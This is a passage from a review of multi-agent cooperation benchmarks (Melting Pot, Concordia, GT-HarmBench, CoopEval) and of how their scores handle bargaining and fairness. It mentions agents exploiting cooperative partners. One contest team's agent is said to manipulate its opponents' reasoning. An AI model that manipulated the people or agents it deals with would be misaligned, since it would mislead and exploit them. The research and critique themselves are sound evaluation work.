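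These scenarios mostly test whether an agent can recognise what its partner is doing and adjust. This is a real part of bargaining, because in Schelling's account someone who faces a binding commitment does best to give in, so a negotiator needs to recognise one. But a bot trained always to pick Bach never bluffs, and it keeps picking Bach however long the visitor holds out. In Leibo and colleagues' formal definition, fixing the bots' behaviour turns a game for N players into a game for the m focal players alone. A lone visitor is therefore solving a one-player problem in which the partner is part of the environment.

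If developers selected agents by these scores, they could get agents that give way to anyone stubborn enough. Another developer could take advantage of this by building an agent that never gives way, just as a player who insists on a favourite fairness rule gains at the expense of one who accepts both. Including some bots that yield after a few failed meetings would make the test harder, because the visitor would have to decide how long to hold out.

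The 2021 version also had "universalization" scenarios, in which copies of one agent play every role. In Bach or Stravinsky, these can expose stubbornness, since an agent that insists on its favourite in both roles gets nothing against itself. In Allelopathic Harvest, they hide stubbornness. Leibo and colleagues point out that the copies all have the same incentives, so the conflict over colours disappears.

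Melting Pot contains an open contest between evenly matched groups. In the default version of Allelopathic Harvest, eight players who prefer red and eight who prefer green have to settle on one colour. But the agents play this version during training, with partners that are learning alongside them. In the test scenarios, either the bots have a majority and their own convention, or the residents have already formed a convention.

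### High scores without cooperation

A focal agent can also score well by taking more for itself. In one Territory scenario, a visitor joins four bots that claim moderate areas and mostly tolerate their neighbours. Agapiou and colleagues note that the visitor can do well by claiming a large territory. In a Chicken scenario, a visitor meets seven bots that always play "dove", the yielding move. Two doves get 3 each, but when a "hawk" meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove gets 2, so the visitor does best by always playing hawk.

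Whether the visitor's choice to play hawk is uncooperative depends on the welfare function. A hawk and a dove get 7 in total and two doves get 6, so playing hawk is better by total payoff but worse by the payoff of the worst-off player. If the players took turns as hawk, they would average 3.5 each, more than the 3 each they get by always playing dove. The bots never take a turn as hawk, and a visitor that offered them one would lower its own score.

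The secondary measures would reveal some of this, because they include the bots' rewards. Leibo and colleagues applied them to "prosocial" agents, which had trained on the average reward of all players instead of their own. In Chicken, these agents greatly increased the bots' average reward but made rewards slightly less equal among the bots. The equality measure compares the bots only with each other, so it doesn't show how the focal agents and the bots divided the gains.

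On the main score, prosocial agents did worse overall than self-interested ones, although they were the only agents to do significantly better than random in Clean Up. In Bach or Stravinsky, two kinds of prosocial agent did about as well as their self-interested counterparts in training, but came closer to random play with unfamiliar partners. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

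That explanation fits Stag Hunt, where the same thing happened, better than it fits Bach or Stravinsky, where nobody gains by failing to match. Shared rewards make each concert worth 2.5 to both players, so the prosocial agents had in effect trained on pure coordination. They may have settled on arbitrary conventions, like the self-play agents in Hanabi, and never learned to respond to a partner who prefers one concert.

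The rescaled score can mislead even in a plain dilemma. Agapiou and colleagues tested trained agents in the Coins substrate, a version of the Coin Game. None had learned to cooperate, but they all seemed to do well because the random agent did so badly.

*Beyond the high score* (2025) analyzed the entries in a 2023 contest based on Melting Pot, using a statistical model to infer each entry's abilities from its performance in different scenarios. Stronger prosocial abilities sometimes went with higher scores, but some lower-scoring agents had stronger cooperative abilities than higher-scoring ones.

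### The Concordia Contest

The Concordia Contest applied the same protocol to language models in late 2024. Concordia is a simulator in which agents describe what they want to do in ordinary language, and a "game master", also run by a language model, decides what happens. The goal, according to the proposal, *The Concordia Contest*, was agents that could cooperate despite competing interests and differing values. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues published the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (December 2025).

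There were five substrates:

| Substrate | Situation | What the players may disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt | Who yields in Chicken |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose each day between striking for higher wages and working | Who bears the cost of the strike |
| Pub Coordination | Friends choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly | Which pub |
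| Haggling | Two to four merchants negotiate the price of fruit | The price |
| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders | What each village contributes |

The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. The teams supplied only the surrounding code, which could, for example, store memories or make the model consider the other players' goals before acting. Using a single model kept costs down and prevented teams with more money from winning by using a better one. The scores therefore compare ways of directing one small model, and they are weak evidence of what the much stronger models of 2026 can do.

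The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-out scenarios, as residents and as visitors. The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the worst to the best result theoretically possible in each scenario. Only five did significantly better than the organisers' "rational agent" baseline. Several teams said their agents had done much better in development, which suggests they had tuned the agents too closely to the public scenarios.

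The top agents then played one another. MegaMind, which had ranked first in the main evaluation by Elo (a rating system from chess), came last of six in the final, below the baseline. Other ranking methods put it fourth, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but its success clearly depended on its partners. The winner by every method tried to find common ground with other agents while still pursuing its own profit.

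This final only partly tested cooperation with strangers. The agents had different designers, but the same model, Gemma 2, produced all of their words. If Gemma 2 tends to describe splitting the difference as fair, for example, agents built on it will often agree on a price, while agents built on different models might not.

### How hard negotiation was

Before the contest, the designers tagged each substrate with the abilities they thought it required. Smith and colleagues estimated that each of five tags lowered an average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, convention following and discouraging antisocial behaviour. They take this as a sign that the benchmark works as intended, because agents did worse in scenarios that demanded more cooperative skill.

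With only five substrates, however, it is hard to separate the effect of a tag on scores from the effect of the game. Pub Coordination is the only substrate tagged with coordination, and Reality Show is the only one tagged with convention following. A low score in Pub Coordination could come from some other feature of the game, such as the closed pubs, rather than from poor coordination. Negotiation appears in Haggling and State Formation, and persuasion in every substrate except Haggling.

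If both of those tags lowered scores, then State Formation, which has both and requires agents to win over a village, was probably difficult. Haggling, in which agents try to agree on a price, may have been comparatively easy. This would fit the paper's summary, in which agents had moderate success at negotiation but struggled with persuasion and enforcing norms.

The tag also covers only part of what a cooperative negotiator does. Smith and colleagues define negotiation scenarios as those where agents must communicate with others to get the best outcome for themselves, so an agent could excel by persuading its partner to accept very little.

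### Cooperative and non-cooperative strategies

The paper gives two accounts of scoring. In the first, an ideal, the designers follow Schelling's later work on choices between two options and divide the players' possible joint strategies into cooperative and non-cooperative sets. An agent's score is then the proportion of players who play jointly cooperative strategies. Smith and colleagues say this lets them use existing knowledge of what counts as cooperation and avoid the problem of comparing one person's welfare with another's.

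In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all four welfare functions described earlier select mutual cooperation, so the designers can put that outcome in the cooperative set without choosing among the functions or deciding whether one player's point is worth as much as another's.

In a bargaining problem, the cooperative set can include every agreement, but then the score contains no information about who got what. It can instead include only some agreements, such as those at a fair price, but that requires a rule for what is fair, which brings back the comparison the set was meant to avoid. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the total-payoff rule would include Bach, while the worst-off rule would include Stravinsky.

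Labor Collective Action raises a similar problem about whose interests count. The paper says a successful strike benefits all, but "all" evidently means the workers, since the boss, who is also a character in the game, has to pay the higher wages. If striking is the cooperative strategy, the designers have taken a position on a dispute between workers and an employer. That position may be reasonable, but it does not follow from the game's structure.

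The second account describes what happened in the contest. In each substrate, a language model assigned every agent a score based on the outcome, and the organisers ranked agents by their average individual returns. The Cooperative AI Foundation told entrants the same on its *Cooperative AI Contest* page. Smith and colleagues justify this ranking by saying that the scenarios were designed so that an agent could do well for itself only by cooperating skilfully, and that individual success could therefore serve as a measure of cooperation.

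This justification also works best for dilemmas with one cooperative outcome. In a negotiation, an agent must reach a deal to gain anything, but once a deal is within reach, it can gain more by giving its partner less. The same deal can therefore score quite differently under the two accounts.

### The price of an apple and the choice of a pub

Suppose a seller in Haggling paid 1 coin for an apple that is worth 3 coins to a buyer. Any price between 1 and 3 benefits both, and the price determines how they divide a gain of 2. Under the first account, every such deal is fully cooperative. Under the second, if an agent's return is its profit, these are the scores on a scale from no deal to the agent's best possible deal:

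| Price | Both count as cooperative | Seller's score | Buyer's score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.8 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| No deal | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only the seller is a focal agent, the score depends heavily on the split, and the seller who bargains hardest and still gets a deal scores best. The price doesn't affect the average if both merchants are focal agents. On this scale, two merchants who always reached a deal would average 0.5, the highest possible average. The contest's average of 0.426 therefore shouldn't be read as 42.6% of perfect cooperation, at least where the players had something to divide.

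Pub Coordination has the structure of Bach or Stravinsky, although the paper says it involves no explicit conflict, only a tension between staying together and going to one's favourite pub. If three friends prefer one pub and two prefer another, the first account could count either pub as a success if everyone goes there. Individual returns would probably reward an agent for bringing the others to its favourite.

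Smith and colleagues describe both games in words and leave the payoff formulas to the contest's code, so their paper does not establish whether the division of gains affected the scores. The use of individual returns suggests that it did, as does the description of Haggling, which mentions a tension between personal gain and the partner's willingness to trade. The published rankings don't show whether the winning agents reached more deals or only better ones for themselves.

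In one of the sample dialogues, a merchant named Maeve says that she paid two coins each for some bruised apples, offers them for one and a half, and then suggests one and a quarter. A language model's summary of her behaviour includes praise for her flexibility and cooperative intent. She was offering to sell at a loss if she was telling the truth about what she paid, but she may have got a good price if she was bluffing. In another dialogue, a merchant named Ivy fails to reach a deal, and she is also described as having cooperative intent. Neither summary includes how much there was to gain or who would have gained it.

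Some contestants were also unsure what the contest rewarded. In a survey, teams reported that the rankings did not always match their intuitive idea of cooperation. One team described its agent as adversarial, said it manipulated its opponents' reasoning, and called the environment zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always another's loss.

### Reasons for a known right answer

The designers had good reasons to keep the scoring simple. Each Concordia scenario varies the setting and the number of players, which makes raw scores hard to compare. A fixed idea of cooperation gives every scenario the same target and lets researchers rank agents without first defending a theory of fairness. In both benchmarks, bots with set behaviour make it easier to trace a result to the focal agent. If two adaptive negotiators fail to agree, either or both may be responsible, but a focal agent that never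 adjusts to a predictable bot has clearly made a mistake.

These advantages are greatest where cooperation has one meaning. A scenario in which free riders join the residents of Clean Up can show whether the residents keep the river clean, and few people would dispute that they should. But applying the same method to Haggling or Allelopathic Harvest removes the bargaining over terms that distinguishes those games from Clean Up. Either the bots have settled the terms in advance, or every set of terms gets the same score, or the agent gets credit for terms that favour it.

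Researchers could recover some of what is lost without choosing a single welfare function. They could report how often agents reach an agreement separately from how the agreements divide the gains. They could include the focal agents as well as the bots in measures of equality, and score each outcome under several welfare functions, as Stastny and colleagues did. For Allelopathic Harvest, they could train one population until red became the convention and another until green did, then put eight agents from each in the same field so that neither group had a majority to conform to.

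## GT-HarmBench and CoopEval: language models in standard dilemmas

Two benchmarks from 2026 return to small payoff matrices and have language models play the games. GT-HarmBench presents six classic games as stories about AI risk. CoopEval tests which rule changes get selfish players to cooperate in four social dilemmas. Neither set of games includes an asymmetric bargaining problem, but GT-HarmBench includes the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, and one of CoopEval's dilemmas becomes a bargaining problem when players can write contracts.

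### How GT-HarmBench works

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started from 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could cause harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked out 604 entries that involve several parties acting strategically and matched each one to the games that might describe it, three on average. It then wrote a story for each match and discarded stories that were unrealistic or did not fit the game, which left 1,535. In one, a Prisoner's Dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision.

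Each story has two versions, one for each party. The model reads them separately and recommends an action in each, so in effect two copies of it play each other once without talking. The pair scores a point if the two actions lead to an outcome with the highest possible total payoff, and nothing otherwise. These are the averages for 15 models:

| Game | Scenarios | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 490 | 0.47 |
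| Chicken | 379 | 0.77 |
| Stag Hunt | 317 | 0.57 |
| Pure coordination | 180 | 0.80 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 141 | 0.47 |
| No Conflict | 28 | 1.00 |

No Conflict is a sanity check in which the same option is best for both players whatever the other does.

### Why all six games are symmetric

By a standard count, 12 of the 144 strategically distinct games with two players and two actions are symmetric. Cobben and colleagues kept the six best known of these, mainly because asymmetric games mix the question of whether to cooperate with differences between the players' roles. They argue that a regulator and a firm, for example, face the same underlying dilemma as players in a symmetric game, even though the regulator has powers that the firm lacks. A set this small can also be studied case by case, and every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy.

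They acknowledge in an appendix that many safety-critical situations are asymmetric, but they expect their findings to carry over to asymmetric versions of the same dilemmas because the tension between individual and collective interest remains.

Cobben and colleagues exclude differences between roles. This is a reasonable way to isolate the temptation to defect, which remains in a Prisoner's Dilemma even when the payoffs are unequal. It works less well for Bach or Stravinsky, because the symmetric version has an obvious fair solution and the asymmetric version does not. The parties to a negotiation often disagree about exactly these differences between roles.

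### Three welfare functions with the same answer

Cobben and colleagues considered three welfare functions: total payoff, the payoff of the worst-off player, and the Nash product, which multiplies the players' gains over their lowest payoffs in the game. The three select the same outcomes in 90% of scenarios and differ only in Chicken, so the main results use total payoff alone.

The agreement depends on symmetry, as the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky shows. The two matches are worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), and no rule prefers either. Now double the column player's payoffs. Both players have the same incentives as before, but two of the three rules now select different concerts:

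| Rule | Original: (3, 2) or (2, 3) | Doubled: (3, 4) or (2, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | Tie, 5 to 5 | Stravinsky, 8 to 7 |
| Worst-off player | Tie, 2 to 2 | Bach, 3 to 2 |
| Nash product | Tie, 6 to 6 | Tie, 12 to 12 |

A benchmark that gave points only for the highest total payoff would now give a pair that met at Bach the same score as a pair that didn't meet.

Cobben and colleagues checked whether their results depend on the exact payoffs. They redrew each scenario's payoffs 1,000 times, keeping them in the same order and, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, keeping mutual cooperation best for the group. The best outcome changed only in Chicken. But each redraw changed both players' payoffs in the same way, which preserved the games' symmetry. Cobben and colleagues argue that symmetry puts the players on a common scale and so justifies weighting them equally. That is reasonable for these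 games, but the argument can't be used to compare players' payoffs in a game that isn't symmetric.

Chicken is a limited exception. In 61% of its scenarios, the total payoff is highest when both players swerve. In another 33%, the total is the same whether both swerve or only one does, and in the remaining 6%, or 23 scenarios, it is higher if only one swerves. Those 23 are the only scenarios in which the total-payoff rule rejects the outcome that the worst-off rule selects. Even there, a disagreement between the rules would do little harm, because an agent that follows the worst-off rule swerves, and the players crash only if neither does.

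GT-HarmBench can't reveal normative disagreement, because an agent built to maximise total payoff and one built to help the worst-off player would aim for the same outcomes in nearly every scenario. Even if their aims differed, self-play would hide the disagreement.

Cobben and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of four models and found both kinds of argument. Arguments about total welfare were 21 percentage points more common when the outcome was optimal than when it wasn't, and arguments about fairness or the worst-off party were 13 points more common. Both kinds of reasoning favour the same choice in these games, so we can't tell what the models would do if the two conflicted.

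### Ranking the models by Bach or Stravinsky

Bach or Stravinsky supplies 9% of the scenarios, while the Prisoner's Dilemma supplies 32%. A model's overall score therefore depends little on how it handles the one game where players prefer different matches. The table ranks the models by that game instead:

| Model | Overall (rank) | Prisoner's Dilemma | Pure coordination | Bach or Stravinsky (rank) |
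|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.87 (1) | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.68 (1) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.79 (3) | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.66 (2) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 (12=) | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.57 (3=) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 (8=) | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.57 (3=) |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.64 (7) | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.54 (5) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.35 (14) | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.50 (6=) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.46 (12=) | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.50 (6=) |
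| GPT-5 Mini | 0.67 (6) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.48 (8) |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 (4) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 (9) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 (2) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.44 (10) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.63 (8=) | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.40 (11=) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.48 (11) | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.40 (11=) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 (5) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.37 (13) |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.33 (15) | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.28 (14) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.59 (10) | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.23 (15) |

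Llama 3.3 70B falls from 2nd to 10th, and Gemini 3 Pro rises from joint 12th to joint 3rd. The models' scores in Bach or Stravinsky have a rank correlation of almost exactly zero with their scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and of 0.77 with their scores in pure coordination. Success in Bach or Stravinsky thus seems to depend on how well a model finds a common choice, and hardly at all on how readily it cooperates in a dilemma.

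Many of the individual ranks are unreliable. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the 15 models five more times on 50 Bach or Stravinsky scenarios (Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast were no longer available), the standard deviations of their scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.09. The small number of scenarios adds uncertainty, since a score near 0.5 based on 141 scenarios has a standard error of about 0.04. Chance could easily produce a gap of 0.12 between two models, and the models ranked 3rd to 10th are all within 0.13 of one another. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.22 below the second-place model, so its fall from 2nd is probably real, but it could as easily have ranked 5th or 12th. With only 15 models, a correlation near zero doesn't rule out a moderate one in either direction.

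### Why the average is no better than chance

The average score in Bach or Stravinsky is 0.47, while two players choosing at random would match half of the time. Suppose a model considers only the payoffs and picks its own side's favourite with probability p. Two copies of it match when one picks its favourite and the other doesn't, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). This probability peaks at 0.5, when p = 0.5, and falls to zero if the model always picks its favourite.

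Both copies need a cue other than the payoffs to do better than 0.5. In one pure coordination story, two hospitals must choose between two standards, Alpha and Beta. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Alpha because it comes first in the alphabet and in the story, and predicted that the other hospital would reason the same way. The same approach works in Bach or Stravinsky if a model accepts its less preferred option when that option is the focal point.

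Cobben and colleagues also replaced the stories with bare payoff matrices in which the options were called Action A and Action B. These are the average scores of the 14 models that played both versions:

| Game | Story | Bare matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Pure coordination | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 0.46 | 0.23 |

The last two rows provide the comparison missing from the LOLA experiments. In both games, two copies of a model must choose the same label from a bare matrix. They nearly always succeed when neither has a preferred label, but usually fail when each prefers a different one. The two Claude models, which did best with the stories, each dropped to 0.11 when preferences conflicted. The failures are therefore probably due to conflicting preferences. The game is symmetric, so normative disagreement is not a likely cause.

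Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, instead rose to 0.94. It also scored 1.00 in pure coordination and zero in No Conflict, where one option is clearly best for both players. It was probably choosing the same label every time, which would mean that the model with the best score in the bare version of the bargaining game ignored the payoffs.

### Cross-play

GT-HarmBench's main results come from self-play, but Cobben and colleagues also report cross-play. A model isn't told who the other player is, so they could pair one model's recorded answer for the first party with another model's answer for the second, without running new games.

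Scores were 6 points lower in cross-play on average. They fell by 13 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 8 in pure coordination, 7 in Stag Hunt and 1 in Chicken, but rose by 6 in Bach or Stravinsky.

Scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma drop in cross-play because the benchmark counts only mutual cooperation as a success. If one model always cooperates and another always defects, they score 1 and 0 in self-play, for an average of 0.5. Paired with each other, they score 0, even though neither has misunderstood the other or changed its behaviour. This explains why the models that did best in self-play lost the most. Claude 4.5 Opus lost 44 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although it still had the highest overall score in cross-play.

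In Bach or Stravinsky, mixing models has the opposite effect. Two models match more often when one usually chooses its own favourite and the other usually gives way than when either plays a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 gained 22 points and GPT-5 Nano 21, while the two Claude models lost 9 and 10, presumably because their partners did not respond to the same cues. If one model always chose its own favourite and the other always gave way, the pair would get a full score, even though only one of them would ever get its favourite.

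### CoopEval: changing the rules of a dilemma

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, wanted to know which changes to a game lead selfish players to cooperate. They told every model to maximise its own points and used four dilemmas:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, both sellers receive that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller receives its price plus 2 and the other receives the same price minus 2. Since undercutting by one always pays, rational sellers end up at 2.
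- In the Trust Game, an investor decides whether to invest more money, and a trustee decides whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing pays 10 each. If the investor invests and the trustee keeps everything, they get 0 and 20, and if neither cooperates, they get 4 each.
- In the Public Goods Game, three players each keep or contribute one unit. Contributions grow by half and are then split equally, so a contributor gets back only half of what it put in.

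Tewolde and colleagues had six language models play in every possible pairing, including with copies of themselves, and in every possible trio in the Public Goods Game. With three repetitions, the models made more than 50,000 decisions. The researchers tested four kinds of change, which they call mechanisms.

With repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and can see the last three rounds. With reputation, players get new partners each round and can look up what those partners did before. In one version, they can also look up the histories of their partners' earlier partners.

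With mediation, a player can delegate its choice of action to a mediator whose plan everyone knows in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate to it and defects if only one does. Delegating is then never worse for a player than defecting, and if both delegate, each gets 2 instead of 1.

A contract attaches payments to actions. Suppose anyone who defects must pay the other player 2 points. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 1 point instead of 3, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other player does.

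The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which higher-earning models gradually replace lower-earning ones. The simulation doesn't cover reputation, because partners change too often there for the calculation.

| Mechanism | All pairings | After selection |
|---|---|---|
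| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partners' own history | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost always. Contracts helped most, followed by mediation, which was less effective because GPT-4o and Qwen3 30B often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest. Models cooperated less when they were given more information about their partners' pasts. Tewolde and colleagues suggest this may be because the models handle long histories badly.

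This is good evidence that capable models can recognise when cooperation is worthwhile. It is weaker evidence about whether they can agree on terms, because the cooperative outcome in all four dilemmas gives every player the same payoff. The models' reasoning almost never mentioned unequal payoffs.

Tewolde and colleagues also prove that if every player prefers an outcome to some equilibrium of the original game, that outcome can occur in an equilibrium of the game modified by mediation, contracts, repetition or the fuller version of reputation. For repetition and reputation, further rounds must also be likely enough. Like the folk theorem, the theorem doesn't select among the outcomes that qualify. In the proof for contracts, all players propose the same contract and vote only for that one, so they have somehow agreed on the terms before the game begins.

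### Which contract?

In the experiments, each player proposes a contract and then votes for any number of the proposals. The proposal with the most votes wins, with ties broken at random, but it takes effect only if every player signs it. The players choose mediators by the same kind of vote. Tewolde and colleagues explain that without a vote, the players would face a severe coordination problem whenever several proposals were similar.

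In most of the dilemmas, it matters little which useful contract wins. The payments depend on what a player does, not on who the player is, so when everyone cooperates, each player pays as much as it receives and the payoffs stay equal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma and the Public Goods Game, universal cooperation is also the only outcome with the highest total payoff. Players have even less to disagree about when choosing a mediator, since a mediator must choose the same action for everyone who delegates.

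The Trust Game is different because the total is 20 whenever the investor invests, whether or not the trustee shares. Suppose a contract makes anyone who defects pay the other player t points. If t is above 10, the trustee prefers to share, and both get 10. If t is between 4 and 10, the trustee prefers to keep the returns and pay t, so the investor gets t and the trustee gets 20 − t. The investor still invests, because otherwise it would get only 4.

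| Payment t | Trustee's choice | Investor gets | Trustee gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Keep the returns and pay | 5 | 15 |
| 7 | Keep the returns and pay | 7 | 13 |
| 9 | Keep the returns and pay | 9 | 11 |
| 11 | Share the returns | 10 | 10 |

All four contracts give both players more than the 4 they would get without one, and none can be improved for one player without hurting the other. The investor likes the last contract best and the trustee likes the first, so allowing contracts solves the social dilemma but creates a bargaining problem over which contract to choose.

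The voting rule then settles that problem. Suppose the investor proposes t = 11, the trustee proposes t = 5, and each can vote for its own proposal or for both. If the winning contract is always signed, the expected payoffs are:

| Investor votes for ↓ / Trustee votes for → | Own proposal | Both |
|---|---|---|
| **Own proposal** | 7.5, 12.5 | 10, 10 |
| **Both** | 5, 15 | 7.5, 12.5 |

Each player does better by voting only for its own proposal, whatever the other does, so the vote ends in a tie and the random draw picks the contract. In the protocol from Stastny and colleagues' draft, where agents announce which fairness rules they accept, two players who both insisted on their own rule got nothing. Insisting is safe here because the draw prevents a deadlock and the loser still gains by signing. But the experimenters supplied the draw, whereas two companies or states would first have to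 agree to leave the terms to chance. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that a party that expects to win the original dispute may refuse.

The results hint at such a conflict. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's vote 70 to 90% of the time. Contracts in the Trust Game were one of two exceptions. However, the models may simply have written bad contracts. Apart from Claude Sonnet 4.5, they wrote one that made investing and sharing stable only 50 to 67% of the time. That test can't show which explanation is right, because it would also fail the contract with t = 5, which wastes nothing and merely favours the trustee.

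A designer who looks only at average payoffs can also miss a very uneven division. With contracts, players in the Public Goods Game averaged 1.44 out of a possible 1.5. But Claude averaged only 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if everyone had defected, while Qwen3 30B averaged 1.78. The margins of error are large, at 0.62 for Claude and 0.29 for Qwen, so a few games with huge payments may be responsible.

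### Mediators and contracts as extra sentences

GT-HarmBench also tests mediators and contracts, but only by adding a few sentences to the story. Its mediator privately recommends to each player their action in the outcome with the highest Nash product. Adding the mediator raised the average score of six models from 0.62 to about 0.93, more than any of the other four additions.

CoopEval excludes mediators that only give recommendations, because a selfish player in a Prisoner's Dilemma still does better by defecting. The large gain in GT-HarmBench therefore probably reflects the models' willingness to follow respected advice rather than a change in their incentives. In Bach or Stravinsky, a recommendation can coordinate the players as a shared coin toss would. But the Nash product is the same for both matching outcomes, so someone other than the players has to decide which of them gets its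 favourite.

The contracts in GT-HarmBench increased the average score by only 0.03, and in Chicken they raised the crash rate from 6% of games to 38%. Each player read that the other had signed a binding agreement to swerve. The best reply to a player who is certain to swerve is to go straight, and when both models reasoned this way, they crashed. Non-binding messages, used in place of contracts, raised the crash rate to 26%.

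### Framing, payoff scale and parsing

Some problems with these scores are unrelated to bargaining, so adding asymmetric games would not fix them. The largest is that the scores depend on how the game is framed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached mutual cooperation in 75% of GT-HarmBench's Prisoner's Dilemma stories but in none of the bare payoff matrices, and it almost always defected in CoopEval, which also uses neutral labels. Even when Cobben and colleagues only added numerical payoffs to the stories, scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 points.

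It isn't obvious which version measures cooperation better. When the story is about autonomous weapons, a model's choice may depend on civilian deaths, which the payoffs may not fully reflect. Once those deaths are counted, limiting the weapons might be the better choice whatever the rival does, and then the story is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. The bare matrix avoids this problem but leaves out most of what would matter in a real decision.

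The order of the options also matters. In pure coordination stories with numerical payoffs, randomizing it lowered scores by 10.5 points on average. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.69 to 0.52, barely better than chance. A fixed order therefore gives models a focal point they might not have outside the benchmark.

Payoff scale can also affect how often models cooperate, and some models are far more sensitive to it than others. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate stayed between 37% and 45% across payoff multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, while Grok 4.20's ranged from 27% to 91%. At the two smallest scales, all five models tested cooperated more when told "You are selfish" than when told "You are cooperative". The highest payoff in CoopEval is 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 20 in the Trust Game, so payoff scale could explain some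 of the difference in cooperation between its games.

Finally, the program that turns each model's answer into a move can fail. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier study of seven models after finding that a limit on answer length had caused some models to return nothing, and that the program had silently filled in a fixed move. The error affected all the games and invalidated the results for one model, Kimi K2. In a game where two players try to say the same word, more than a third of the recorded moves were not real answers.

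GT-HarmBench counts an answer that its program can't read as a failure, which affects some models much more than others. Qwen3 30B is last in the main ranking with 0.33. In the cross-play analysis, which leaves out unreadable answers, its self-play score is 0.43, ahead of Grok 4.1 Fast. The difference implies that the program could not read at least one of Qwen's two answers in roughly a quarter of the scenarios.

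## Language models in Bach or Stravinsky and the Bargaining Table

GT-HarmBench's players meet only once, so they can't take turns between Bach and Stravinsky. People who play the game repeatedly often take turns. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would do the same. The expanded version (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) has the same title and adds Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. These models are now several generations old, but later studies have copied the experiment's format.

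### GPT-4 and a partner that takes turns

The models first played 144 different two-player, two-option games against one another and against copies of themselves, for ten rounds each. Akata and colleagues divided each model's total payoff by the most it could have earned if both players had acted entirely in its favour. On this measure, GPT-4 scored 0.87 in the Prisoner's Dilemma family and 0.80 in the "biased" family, which includes Bach or Stravinsky. The other four models also scored lower in the biased family.

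A high score here doesn't mean that a model cooperated. In the paper's standard Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 8 each and mutual defection 5 each, while a lone defector gets 10 and its partner nothing. Mutual cooperation therefore scores 0.8, and exploiting a partner who always cooperates scores 1. GPT-4 did well mostly by defecting. When its partner defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. It did forgive the partner, from the third round on, if the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. (Both players knew that the game would last ten rounds, in which case constant defection is the equilibrium.)

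In the paper's Bach or Stravinsky, when both players choose the same concert, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose different concerts, neither gets any. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternates between the two concerts. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in half of the rounds. Over ten rounds, that gives GPT-4 50 points and its partner 35, whereas following the partner's alternation would have given them 85 each. Always choosing its favourite therefore lowered GPT-4's own score, which defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not do. The behaviour persisted when the researchers reordered or renamed the options, told a different cover story or changed the points awarded.

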